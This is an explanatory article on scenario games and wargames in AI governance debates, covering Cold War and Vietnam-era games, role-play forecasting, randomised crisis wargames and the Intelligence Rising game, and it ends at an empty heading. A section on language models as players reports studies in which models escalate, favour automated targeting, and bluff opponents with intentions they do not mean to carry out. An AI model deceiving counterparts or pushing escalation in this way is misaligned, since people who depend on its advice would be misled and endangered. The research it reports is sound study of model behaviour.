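# Scenario games and simulations in AI governance debates

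## What scenario games are and what they are expected to do for a debate

A scenario game is an exercise in which people take roles in an imagined situation, make decisions and face the consequences. The method developed in the military as wargaming. In the 1820s two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of a *Kriegsspiel*. The chief of the Prussian general staff introduced it to the army, and other countries copied it. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now use such games too, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Since the late 2010s researchers have also built them for AI governance, which covers the laws, company rules and international agreements meant to steer advanced AI. One example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race between states and companies.

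Promoters of scenario games hope to get past the dispute between people who think dangerous AI is close and want strong measures now, and people who think it is distant or imaginary and see little to discuss. They argue that if both sides are given a future in which dangerous AI has arrived, they will have to talk about what to do. Afterwards, they will have a shared story to refer to, even if they still disagree about how likely it was. Whether the games achieve this has to be tested, and players' enthusiasm is not enough to show that they do.

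The following session is invented but typical. Sixteen people split into four teams, two playing governments and two playing AI companies. A facilitator explains that one company has a system that does most of its own research, and that its rival is a few months behind. Each team has twenty minutes to write down two actions without seeing what the others have chosen. One company delays its product and asks its government for protection against theft, while the other government prepares to steal from it. The facilitator collects the teams' choices, works out how they affect one another, rolls a die where the result is uncertain, and describes the world six months later. The teams then choose again. After four or five rounds, everyone steps out of role and discusses what they did and why.

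### Forms of game

Most AI games are tabletop exercises, in which players sit around a table and talk through a scenario with a facilitator, usually for two to six hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the tabletop exercise between two other formats, the decision game and the full-scale wargame. A decision game lasts an hour or two. Participants read a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their answers, which usually don't affect the story. A full-scale wargame runs for several days and can take a year or more to plan.

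Some events called "tabletops" are barely games. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* sets out a basic form for American emergency managers in which the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems, so participants' choices don't affect what happens. By contrast, NATO's handbook for novice wargamers requires players to make decisions against some resistance, such as a rival, a shortage of money or missing information, and then respond to the results. The difference matters for AI debates because people discussing a fixed scenario never have to deal with the consequences of the policies they recommend.

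Games also differ in how much freedom players have. In a free-form game, players may attempt anything they can describe, and someone judges whether it works. In a rule-bound game, they pick from set moves with set effects. In an article on military education, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at the research organisation RAND, argues that loosely structured role play lets players bring in their own expertise and learn from one another, but that the instructor cannot check everything they learn and play can entrench mistaken beliefs. Tightly structured games are better at showing how a system works, provided the designer has modelled it correctly, and nobody can yet be sure of that for advanced AI.

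A scenario set consists of several written futures for readers to consider together, with no game to play. Its writers present none of them as the forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the practice to the strategist Herman Kahn at RAND in the 1960s. They credit the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to navigate the 1973 oil crisis, with making it popular in business. Planners choose these futures because they are plausible, even if they are not likely.

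### Who decides what happens

Adjudication means deciding what players' actions lead to, whether through a facilitator, a rule or a dice roll. Early *Kriegsspiel* umpires used tables and dice. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that by the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Both approaches survive. Under rigid adjudication the rules determine the result, under free adjudication the umpire does, and under semi-rigid adjudication the umpire may overrule the result the rules produce. Umpires may rule in private or with the players present. In matrix games, which NATO classes as adjudication by consensus, the players decide the likely result by argument, sometimes with a weighted dice roll.

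The choice of adjudication method affects the story players take from a game. Epstein measured how much by having AI umpires rule on 378 player actions from nine runs of one exercise with scripted players. For each action, the player claimed some odds of success, the umpire turned the claim into a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only how the target was set. When the same AI umpire ruled on the same actions a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because the reversals mostly cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

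This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it measures consistency rather than correctness. It also covers only AI umpires, and human umpires may be more or less consistent. Still, it gives some reason to expect that two groups playing the same free-form game will end up with different histories, partly because of the umpire.

Epstein borrows a phrase from the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator "the dominant player". In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) worry that, in the worst case, umpires push the game towards a result that its sponsor wanted beforehand. An organiser who fears a fast AI catastrophe and also rules on the players' attempts to avert one is open to that suspicion, deservedly or not. Sceptics who think the umpire rigged the ending will resent it and learn little from the game. NATO advises that players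 must find the results believable.

### Games that inform and games that teach

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a scheme, published by Bartels in 2020, that lists four purposes for running policy games. The examples here are invented.

- System exploration draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Officials and engineers might play through the theft of an AI model to find out who would notice first.
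- Alternative conditions games compare decisions under different circumstances, for example the same crisis with and without a hotline between two capitals.
- Innovation games look for options that nobody has yet put on the table.
- Evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard, such as whether a ministry followed its own emergency plan.

All four collect information for someone to use after the game. Teaching is a separate aim, because it is meant to change the player. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College drew this distinction in 1966, in a passage that the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes. He wrote that a game can give commanders experience of making decisions or information about decisions, and that it is better for the designer to choose one as the main objective. In practice, most games provide some of both.

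The hope that scenario games will improve the AI debate is about teaching, because it concerns how playing affects the players. Even a careful record showing that most company teams neglected safety work cannot support that hope, because it describes only behaviour inside a game. Researchers would have to study the players after the game to learn whether they argue differently.

### Takeoff speed and conditional questions

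Much of the AI dispute depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, which takes months in a fast takeoff and decades in a slow one. The speed matters for policy because measures take time to put in place. A treaty with inspections takes years because it needs negotiators, ratification in several legislatures and trained inspectors. A licensing law needs drafting, a vote and an agency with staff. An order to halt a particular training run could take effect in days, if someone has already worked out who has the authority to give it.

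If takeoff takes decades, governments can wait for evidence, legislate, and amend the laws when they find mistakes, but if it takes months, they have only the measures they prepared earlier and whatever an executive can order immediately. A fast takeoff strengthens the case for signing a treaty early and makes one begun late nearly useless, so two people who both expect a fast takeoff may draw opposite conclusions about whether to pursue a treaty.

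Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), who facilitated the game Intelligence Rising, report in the preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that government policy in the game was slow and mostly reactive, with states constantly dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI. These are the recollections of the people who ran the simulation, so they illustrate how policy can lag behind AI but cannot measure how real governments would perform. The facilitators were also struck by how widely people's views differ on the path that AI progress might take.

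A conditional question has the form "if X happens, what should be done?" People can answer it while disagreeing on how likely X is. Ordinary probability theory shows what such questions separate. Let *s* stand for a takeoff speed and "need" for the proposition that the world needs an AI treaty. Then

P(need) = Σₛ P(s) × P(need | s)

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible speed by the probability that a treaty is needed at that speed, then adds the results. With only two speeds, fast and slow, the sum has two terms. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs of people.

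| Person | P(fast) | P(need if fast) | P(need if slow) | P(need) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Carla | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| David | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Anna's total is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, and Ben's is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23. They are 0.33 apart on whether a treaty is needed, even though they agree on what each future would require. The whole gap comes from their views on takeoff speed. It equals the difference in their P(fast), 0.55, times 0.60, which is how much a fast takeoff raises the probability that a treaty is needed. Takeoff speed is their crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind on the main point in dispute.

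Carla and David have the same totals and so the same gap. They agree entirely about speed but differ on whether treaties do any good, and forecasting will not resolve that disagreement. If a poll's only question were "Do we need a treaty?", their answers would look the same as Anna and Ben's.

Suppose each pair now plays a game about a fast takeoff. Anna and Ben find that they agree at 0.80, although their totals outside the game remain 0.56 and 0.23. Carla and David find themselves at 0.70 and 0.30, further apart than when they started. Only the first session would look like agreement, but a good facilitator might count both as successes because each pair now knows what it is arguing about.

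A game can also narrow a disagreement without providing evidence. If an afternoon playing through a vivid fast-takeoff scenario raises Ben's probability of a fast takeoff from 0.05 to 0.30, his total rises to 0.38 and his gap with Anna falls from 0.33 to 0.18. A survey would record this as convergence. But the organisers chose the scenario, so playing through it gives Ben no evidence about its likelihood, and NATO warns that wargames are not predictive. Anyone who measures a narrowing gap therefore needs to know which of the numbers changed. The calculation also assumes that Anna and Ben mean the same thing by "fast" and "need", and a session may be useful just for revealing that they do not.

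### Two kinds of polarisation

Polarisation is the distance between opposed groups, either in what they think (opinion polarisation) or in how they feel about each other (affective polarisation). Researchers commonly measure opinion polarisation by asking both groups the same question, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and subtracting one average from the other. Some also look at how widely answers spread, or how many people are at the two ends of the scale. The standard instrument for affective polarisation is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their own side and the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates her own side 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50.

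Players' opinions and their feelings towards the other side need not change together. Two groups might leave a game with their views on a treaty still averaging 8 and 3, but feel much warmer towards each other after watching the other side struggle with the same choices. Opinions can also shift without converging. If the averages go from 8 and 3 to 9 and 4, both groups have changed their views but remain as far apart as before. Knowing that many players changed their minds is therefore not enough to tell whether polarisation changed.

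### From a game to a better decision

Spelled out, the case for scenario games in AI governance is a chain of four links:

1. Play gives people who disagree a shared reference.
2. The shared reference prompts them to ask conditional questions.
3. Conditional questions reduce the disagreement, or locate it.
4. Less disagreement, or disagreement in a known place, improves decisions.

NATO says wargaming can "build consensus and understand diverging perspectives", but cites no study to support this. Consensus and understanding are also different results, as Carla and David show.

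Players' own reactions are reasonable evidence of whether a game has given a debate a shared reference. Organisers can ask players straight after the session what they took from it, and some months later whether they have used the scenario in an argument with someone on the other side. The later answer is better evidence, because a player can enjoy the session and never mention it again.

To study how a game affects the way people handle conditional questions, researchers need to compare the same people before and after play. In a survey, they can ask how likely a fast takeoff is and, separately, whether a treaty would be needed at each takeoff speed. The answers would fill every column of the table above. Recordings of discussions would also show whether people who used to reply "that won't happen" have begun to say what they would do if it did.

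Before-and-after surveys are not enough to show that play caused a change in disagreement. People who give extreme answers one day tend to give milder ones the next, so groups sorted by their first answers will move closer together even without a game. News may also shift everyone's views in the same week. For games that analyse weapons and crises, Goldblum and Reddie propose running the game with and without the feature of interest, assigning players to the two versions at random, and repeating the experiment. To test the effect of play itself, a comparison group could read and discuss the same briefing without playing. If the gap between opponents falls by 0.13 among players and by 0.09 among readers, play has contributed 0.04, and the briefing accounts for most of the change. Repetition matters because players in one session share an umpire and a storyline, so twenty people in a room are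 not twenty independent trials. Goldblum and Reddie concede that this method can make a game less realistic and give players less freedom.

To show that a game improved decisions, the evidence has to link it to something an institution did. An example from the UK Ministry of Defence shows how easily that link can be drawn wrongly. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. One of the game's architects made sure the results came up in Parliament, and the ministry credits the game with new mobilisation and crossing plans, joint planning with Belgium, and the Entente Cordiale with France. The claim about the crossing plans is believable, since the game exposed a specific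 shortfall that the planners then addressed. But the game could not have led to the Entente, which Britain and France signed in April 1904, the year before the game.

Dates and documents can establish that a game influenced a decision, but judging whether it improved the decision requires a standard fixed in advance. For events as unprecedented as an AI takeoff, people will dispute that standard. Scale also matters, according to Bartels. Advocates like to cite the US Naval War College games of the 1920s and 1930s, which shaped tactics in the Pacific war. She attributes the new ideas from those games to running them many times over decades, with different set-ups and a permanent staff analysing the results in between.

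## Nuclear crisis games and the experiments that followed

A political-military game puts players in the place of a government in a crisis, where they have to consider diplomacy and public opinion as well as the armed forces. RAND created the first ones in the early 1950s to work out what nuclear weapons meant for war and international politics. Both mathematicians and social scientists at RAND took part in these "Cold War Games". Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint. Although the two groups were working on the same problem, either group's results alone would have given a misleading idea of how a nuclear crisis goes.

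MIT's Center for International Studies took up the method in 1958. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes the centre's second large game, which lasted three and a half days in September 1960. In the scenario, Soviet-backed rebels had risen against a pro-Western government in a poor country, and the government wanted American help. Seven people played the Soviet Union and seven the United States. Most were well-known diplomats or scholars, and each side had a military adviser. The Soviet team had to behave as the Kremlin probably would, while the American team could try whatever strategy it thought best. A control group of two umpires and five consultants played the rest of the world.

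The teams worked in separate rooms with no direct contact. In each of four rounds, each team worked out what the other side was trying to do, considered its own options and wrote down its moves, on red paper for the Soviets and blue for the Americans. The control group read both sets of moves, judged whether they were plausible, added the reactions of other countries and wrote up the new situation for the next round. On the fourth morning everyone met to explain what they had been trying to do. The debriefing also let them release tension, which Bloomfield suspected interfered with the analysis.

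Keeping the teams apart let them misunderstand each other. In an ordinary meeting, people who misread a rival's intentions are usually corrected at once, but a team in a separate room can build a whole strategy on the mistake. Bloomfield counted these misunderstandings among the most intriguing results. One player was struck by how long a team could pursue a strategy that its opponent had not understood.

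The umpires also steered the game. The organisers wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one. On the second night, the umpires moved the clock forward thirty days and told both sides that their positions were now so bad they would have to consider sending troops. The game ended in fighting. It is therefore weak evidence that such crises escalate, since the escalation depended largely on the umpires' decision.

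Players liked the game. In a questionnaire afterwards, several who had doubted the value of political gaming said they were now convinced, and others named policy views that the game had changed. Bloomfield does not say how many changed their views or in which direction, and he reports no survey from before the game. He did want another institution to repeat the game, and a round-table discussion of the same problem to serve as a control. One player pointed out the difficulty of passing on what the players had learned to people who had not been there.

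### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon ran into that difficulty with its ten SIGMA games on the conflict in Southeast Asia, held between 1962 and 1967. In *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded Hoover Institution panel, historians and wargamers explained that the format resembled MIT's. Teams sent written messages, a control team assessed them and updated the scenario, and everyone met at the end to discuss the outcome. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about fifteen people, who made two moves over four days in April 1964 under free adjudication. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the third played China.

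The Pentagon played SIGMA II-64 that September, when President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and deciding how far to go into the war. The game examined a policy of gradual bombing. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, believed that a government supporting an insurgency abroad would stop if limited attacks convinced it that worse would follow. The American team included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman Earle Wheeler, CIA director John McCone and Air Force chief Curtis LeMay. Harry Rowen, a Defense Department official, played North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh.

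The game opened in an imagined April 1965. The American team called up reserves, sent troops and began bombing, and by the end of the first session it had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. The North Vietnamese team avoided a direct fight. It shelled American airfields, undermined the government in Saigon, publicised the horror of the air raids and kept sending soldiers south. The American team then mined Haiphong harbour and bombed bridges and factories, but the soldiers kept coming. By the last session the American team was planning landings in North Vietnam and strikes on China, and its members disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons.

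The players had found that bombing North Vietnam's industry gave the Americans less leverage than they expected, because the country had a largely self-sufficient farming economy and got its technology from abroad. Players in the earlier SIGMA I game had also seen little that bombing could do to stop the Viet Cong, who could keep going on 15 tons of supplies a day.

Schneider and Ganz (2024) find in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the series kept producing the same conclusions even though the scenarios, rules and players changed: bombing would not win the war, the United States would be unable to keep it limited, and opposition would grow at home. The 1962 game had already led to the warning that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time."

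Some of the praise for these forecasts goes too far. At the Hoover panel, Ganz pointed out that the games had Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they actually landed. That was a good forecast, but the staff wrote it into the opening scenario before anyone played. The failure of the bombing did emerge during play, although the control team had to judge how much punishment North Vietnam could take. According to the Hoover Institution's written summary of the event (2024), Schneider herself warned the audience against rating games by whether they predicted the future.

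### Why the bombing went ahead

The United States began a gradually escalating bombing campaign in March 1965, even though some of the most senior advisers had played in the games.

McCone and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball wrote to his superior to ask why the government was contemplating air attacks after a game had shown that they did not work. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought they put human emotion ahead of rational calculation of damage, and Bundy found the results too pessimistic. The games thus gave Ball and his opponents a shared event to argue about but did not bring them to agreement. Nobody measured the players' opinions beforehand, so it is unknown how far Ball's and McCone's views moved.

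LeMay had a substantive reason to hold out. Mark Moyar, one of the historians on the panel, points out that the SIGMA games mostly examined gradual pressure, whereas the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit hard at the start. LeMay himself proposed a 16-day campaign against 96 targets, so he could accept that Hanoi would not give in to step-by-step bombing without giving up his plan. The destruction of every listed target in SIGMA II counts somewhat against him, but he could reply that his plan depended on speed. A second game with the same teams and a heavy opening attack would have come closer to testing the claim on which his position rested, provided he trusted the umpires.

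It is unclear whether the president saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included SIGMA II, believed the president had probably read the findings. Both may be right, since a report on the whole study could have reached the president even if a report on the game did not. Kempster's article is unreliable on some details. It says Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team and calls him Army chief of staff, a post he had left in July. The new Army chief, Harold K. Johnson, did play on that team, so the newspaper probably confused the two men.

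President Johnson might have gone ahead even if he had read every page. H.R. McMaster, a retired general who wrote a history of these decisions, argues that Johnson wanted to get through the election without either a withdrawal or a full-scale war. Gradual bombing let him avoid both. Moyar thinks Johnson expected a long and bloody war but believed leaving would be worse, because communism would then spread through the region. If that is right, he would have learned little from a game showing that the war would be long and bloody. To change his decision, the games would have had to cover the consequences of leaving, but the 1964 games were about escalation. The organisers turned to negotiation only in 1966 and 1967. Robert Johnson's committee also had no alternative strategy that might have prevented a communist victory.

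Schneider suspects that the games may have helped the administration put off the argument. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also a senior official, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. A game can keep high-ranking players busy in the same way. The timing of the 1965 game supports her suspicion that leaders were no longer listening. It began on 26 July, days after the president's main meetings on sending more troops, and he announced his decision on the 28th, while the game was still under way. The senior officials cut their final briefing from a few hours to thirty minutes, and the game's director spent three paragraphs of his report complaining that they had given the game low priority.

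### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, while the Pentagon was playing SIGMA, the RAND researchers Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones were arguing about what such games were good for. They circulated their drafts in the internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). RAND reprinted the exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because Levine felt the issues had not gone away. Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended the games. He was in an odd position, because several of the Hoover panellists trace the theory behind gradual bombing to his writing on threats and signals.

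Levine doubted that games yield evidence, because a game runs once, with one set of players and one control team, and nobody can tell which of them produced the result. He also thought that biases in how people set up and run a game could make it a poor source even of hypotheses. He warned that if a report words a game's result so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, somebody will probably take it for one.

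Schelling answered that games show players possibilities they would not have listed alone. His argument is strong because nobody can list ideas that would never occur to them, but an opponent with different aims can supply some of them. In the SIGMA I game, for instance, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English, with photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. A Pentagon planner listing North Vietnam's likely responses to an air campaign would have thought of troops and anti-aircraft guns but might well have missed such a speech.

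Schelling was right that a game can reveal possibilities, and Levine was right to distrust broader inferences from it. One plausible instance is enough to show that something could happen, even if the game can't be repeated. Estimating how often it would happen takes many comparable runs or evidence from outside the game. Ball's letter shows how easily people confuse these two kinds of claim. He wrote that the game had "demonstrated" that bombing was ineffective, the kind of reading Levine feared. Ball turned out to be right about Vietnam, but the game alone did not justify his certainty. Levine's worry about bias also limits Schelling's argument, because the control team influences which possibilities come up.

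The same distinction applies to games about AI. A facilitator can fairly report that players found a previously overlooked way for an inspection agreement to collapse, but would need much more evidence to claim that such agreements usually collapse.

RAND's own researchers tried to get around the problem. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three games to ask, among other things, how escalation of violence in a game differs from escalation in a real crisis. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game that they could rerun after changing an important variable.

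### Role-play as a forecasting method

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested how well games predict real decisions. He disguised six real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, including a nurses' pay dispute and a museum occupation by protesting artists, and asked participants to pick the decision the parties had made from a short list. Some participants just gave their judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, used whatever methods they liked. Other participants played the people in the dispute and negotiated with each other, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

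| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |

Unaided judgement did about as well as guessing. The role-players, many of them students, did far better than specialists in strategic behaviour.

Part of the gap may come from how Green set up the comparison. Each role-play forecast took about six people, while game theorists usually worked alone and, as volunteers with a short written description, may not have tried very hard. The person writing the descriptions knew how each conflict had ended and could have hinted at the outcome, although all three groups would have benefited from that. The number of conflicts also matters more than the number of forecasts, because with only six conflicts, one or two that happened to suit role-play could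 have raised the average considerably.

A later experiment tested a rival explanation, that role-players do better merely because they see things from the parties' point of view. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves as each party in nine conflicts and think hard about what that party would do, without interacting with anyone. Naval postgraduate students got 31 per cent right and university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts got 60 per cent. Interaction between people seems to supply something that imagining it does not. The finding fits Bloomfield's observation that his teams' strategies did not always unfold in predictable directions.

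This partly answers Levine, since repeated role-play can provide information about real decisions. A single game is less useful. If 64 per cent of role-plays come out right, someone who holds just one has about a one-in-three chance of being misled, even about a pay dispute with a handful of possible outcomes. There are no past AI takeoffs against which to check the method, and the players would have to invent the technology as well as the decisions. Green also measured only the forecasts, not whether the role-players changed their minds about nurses' pay.

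### What randomising a scenario shows

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, this time with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used the International Crisis Wargame as an experiment. Its 580 players formed more than a hundred small teams, each advising the leader of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a crisis with another one. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four versions of the crisis. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable to such an attack, some both, and some neither.

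The teams with vulnerable nuclear command systems did not rush to strike first, despite a common fear that a country unsure of its system would do so before it lost the ability to strike at all. They were, however, more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch. The researchers saw a greater danger in the teams that held an exploit. Confidence in the exploit encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces, which could start a nuclear war that neither side intended.

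Suppose 50 teams have the exploit and 50 do not, and 30 of the first group attack the enemy's nuclear forces, compared with 20 of the second. Random assignment has spread the hawkish and cautious players across both groups, so the 20-percentage-point difference probably comes from the exploit. Without random assignment, the generals might all have been in one group. Random assignment is an advance on SIGMA, where LeMay could always say that different umpires or a different air campaign would have changed the result.

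The comparison still takes place inside one scenario, and a change to the background story might strengthen or weaken the effect of the exploit. It cannot show that 60 per cent of real governments would attack, because the players knew that nobody would die, and few of them had ever advised a president in a nuclear crisis. Small experiments also miss modest effects. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a game in which 48 teams of national security experts handled a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, and found that neither affected the teams' decisions. About twelve teams received each of the four versions of the briefing, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

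These experiments also could not measure whether playing changed the players' minds. They randomised the scenario, but every team played, so the researchers had no non-players to compare them with.

The method could still be useful in the AI debate. Organisers could randomly assign half the tables a six-month takeoff and the other half a twenty-year one, then compare the policies they choose. The difference would show how much takeoff speed affects the players' choices, even if they never agreed on which speed was more likely.

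### Language models as players

Games with a hundred teams are expensive, so replacing the people with software is tempting. The idea is older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues, citing Emery, note that the American military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and also more use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the Taiwan game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The human players were 214 experts from the armed forces, government, intelligence agencies and universities. In each simulated game, a single model received the briefing and a description of six players, wrote out their whole discussion and then stated the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 such games for each set-up and compared how often teams chose each of 21 possible actions.

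GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not closer to the humans on this measure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the new AI weapon for automated targeting. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

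The models were worst at simulating disagreement. Their simulated players made short statements, seldom responded to one another and rarely objected. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to reach agreement through argument. When they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. An organiser who used these models to simulate a group of AI sceptics and a group of people who fear catastrophe might therefore have seen both groups make similar choices.

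Later studies update this picture without overturning it. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models from several companies on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, and all showed some bias depending on which country they were advising. The choice of model therefore partly determines the result, much as the choice of umpire does.

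In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. They signalled intentions they did not mean to act on and reasoned about what their opponents believed, in sharp contrast to the harmony of 2024. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, and the taboo on nuclear weapons did little to restrain them. Payne had no human teams play the same games, so his results cannot show how much the models' behaviour differs from what people would do. In Epstein's re-runs with AI umpires, the same model ruled differently on the same actions, which adds another source of variation.

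Simulated players are still useful for the purpose Schelling had in mind. An organiser can run a scenario a thousand times overnight, with a fast or slow takeoff and with or without a treaty, and have people read the strangest outcomes. Readers can discard the absurd ones and keep the few that nobody had thought of. Organisers could also use simulated runs to find flaws in a scenario before inviting a minister to play it. Relying on how often each outcome occurs is much riskier, because the count depends on the model and the instructions, and Levine's objection to a single game also applies to a thousand runs that share the same bias.

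Simulated players cannot supply the change of mind that people hope for from deliberation. If a simulated minister begins the session against a treaty and ends it in favour, the real minister's view has not changed. She has not had to defend her position to a rival or watch her own policy go wrong. She may learn something from reading the transcript, but the player at MIT had already noticed how hard it was to pass on a game's insights to people who had not taken part. McGeorge Bundy did take part in SIGMA II, and he came out thinking that the results were too pessimistic.

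## Intelligence Rising: a role-playing game about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is mainly meant to change how its players think, whereas the Pentagon ran the SIGMA games to examine a policy. It was developed at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. CSER's undated web page *Intelligence Rising* gives the game's first purpose as making "radically transformative AI" feel more plausible, especially to students and to policy teams in government and business. The designers use that term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

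### From free-form sessions to a charity

In July 2017 Shahar Avin of CSER played through an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. CSER says it "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin developed the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, mostly free-form, with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. To keep play from being too cautious, the facilitators suggested that about one action in ten should be something the real actor had only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

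In one of these sessions, players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the story ended in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a universal basic income. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and insiders put the chance that it was safe at between 25 and 75 per cent.

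These sessions covered many topics, but each had a different cast and different problems, so the designers struggled to find patterns. In late summer 2019 they spent five days in Oxford turning the exercise into a structured tabletop game with eight roles, such as the Chinese president and the head of Alphabet's AI lab. The pandemic then forced them to move the game online. They began testing the online version in April 2020, using Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, and added formal conditions for winning and losing.

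In-person games resumed in 2022, and the same year the organisers set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run the game. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told the news outlet Axios, for *Seeing the future of AI*, that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails. A full game takes four to five hours. An abbreviated one takes about three, but he said attempts to make it shorter had not worked.

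### How a turn works

In the version the organisers used from 2020, four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Each turn represents two years.

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players can describe, from giving visas to AI researchers to blockading Taiwan. The limit forces them to set priorities. An American president who spends both actions on re-election has none left for AI.
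3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones.
4. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep either kind of move secret.
5. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, using the teams' scores, dice and personal judgement. Teams learn privately how their secret moves went, and the facilitator then describes the new state of the world.

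An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator decides it with a weighted dice roll. The facilitator also keeps a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

The technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can deal with or ignore. The tree also includes safety research, but teams have to use the same research capacity for it as for other technologies. At the fourth and last level, a team can build either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems.

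A team that deploys either of these must make a safety roll, in which dice decide whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy at the same time, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If every team has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that no roll fails is 80 per cent with one team, 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) with two, and 51 per cent with three. Each additional team lowers the odds, even if it is as careful as the others.

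### One game from start to finish

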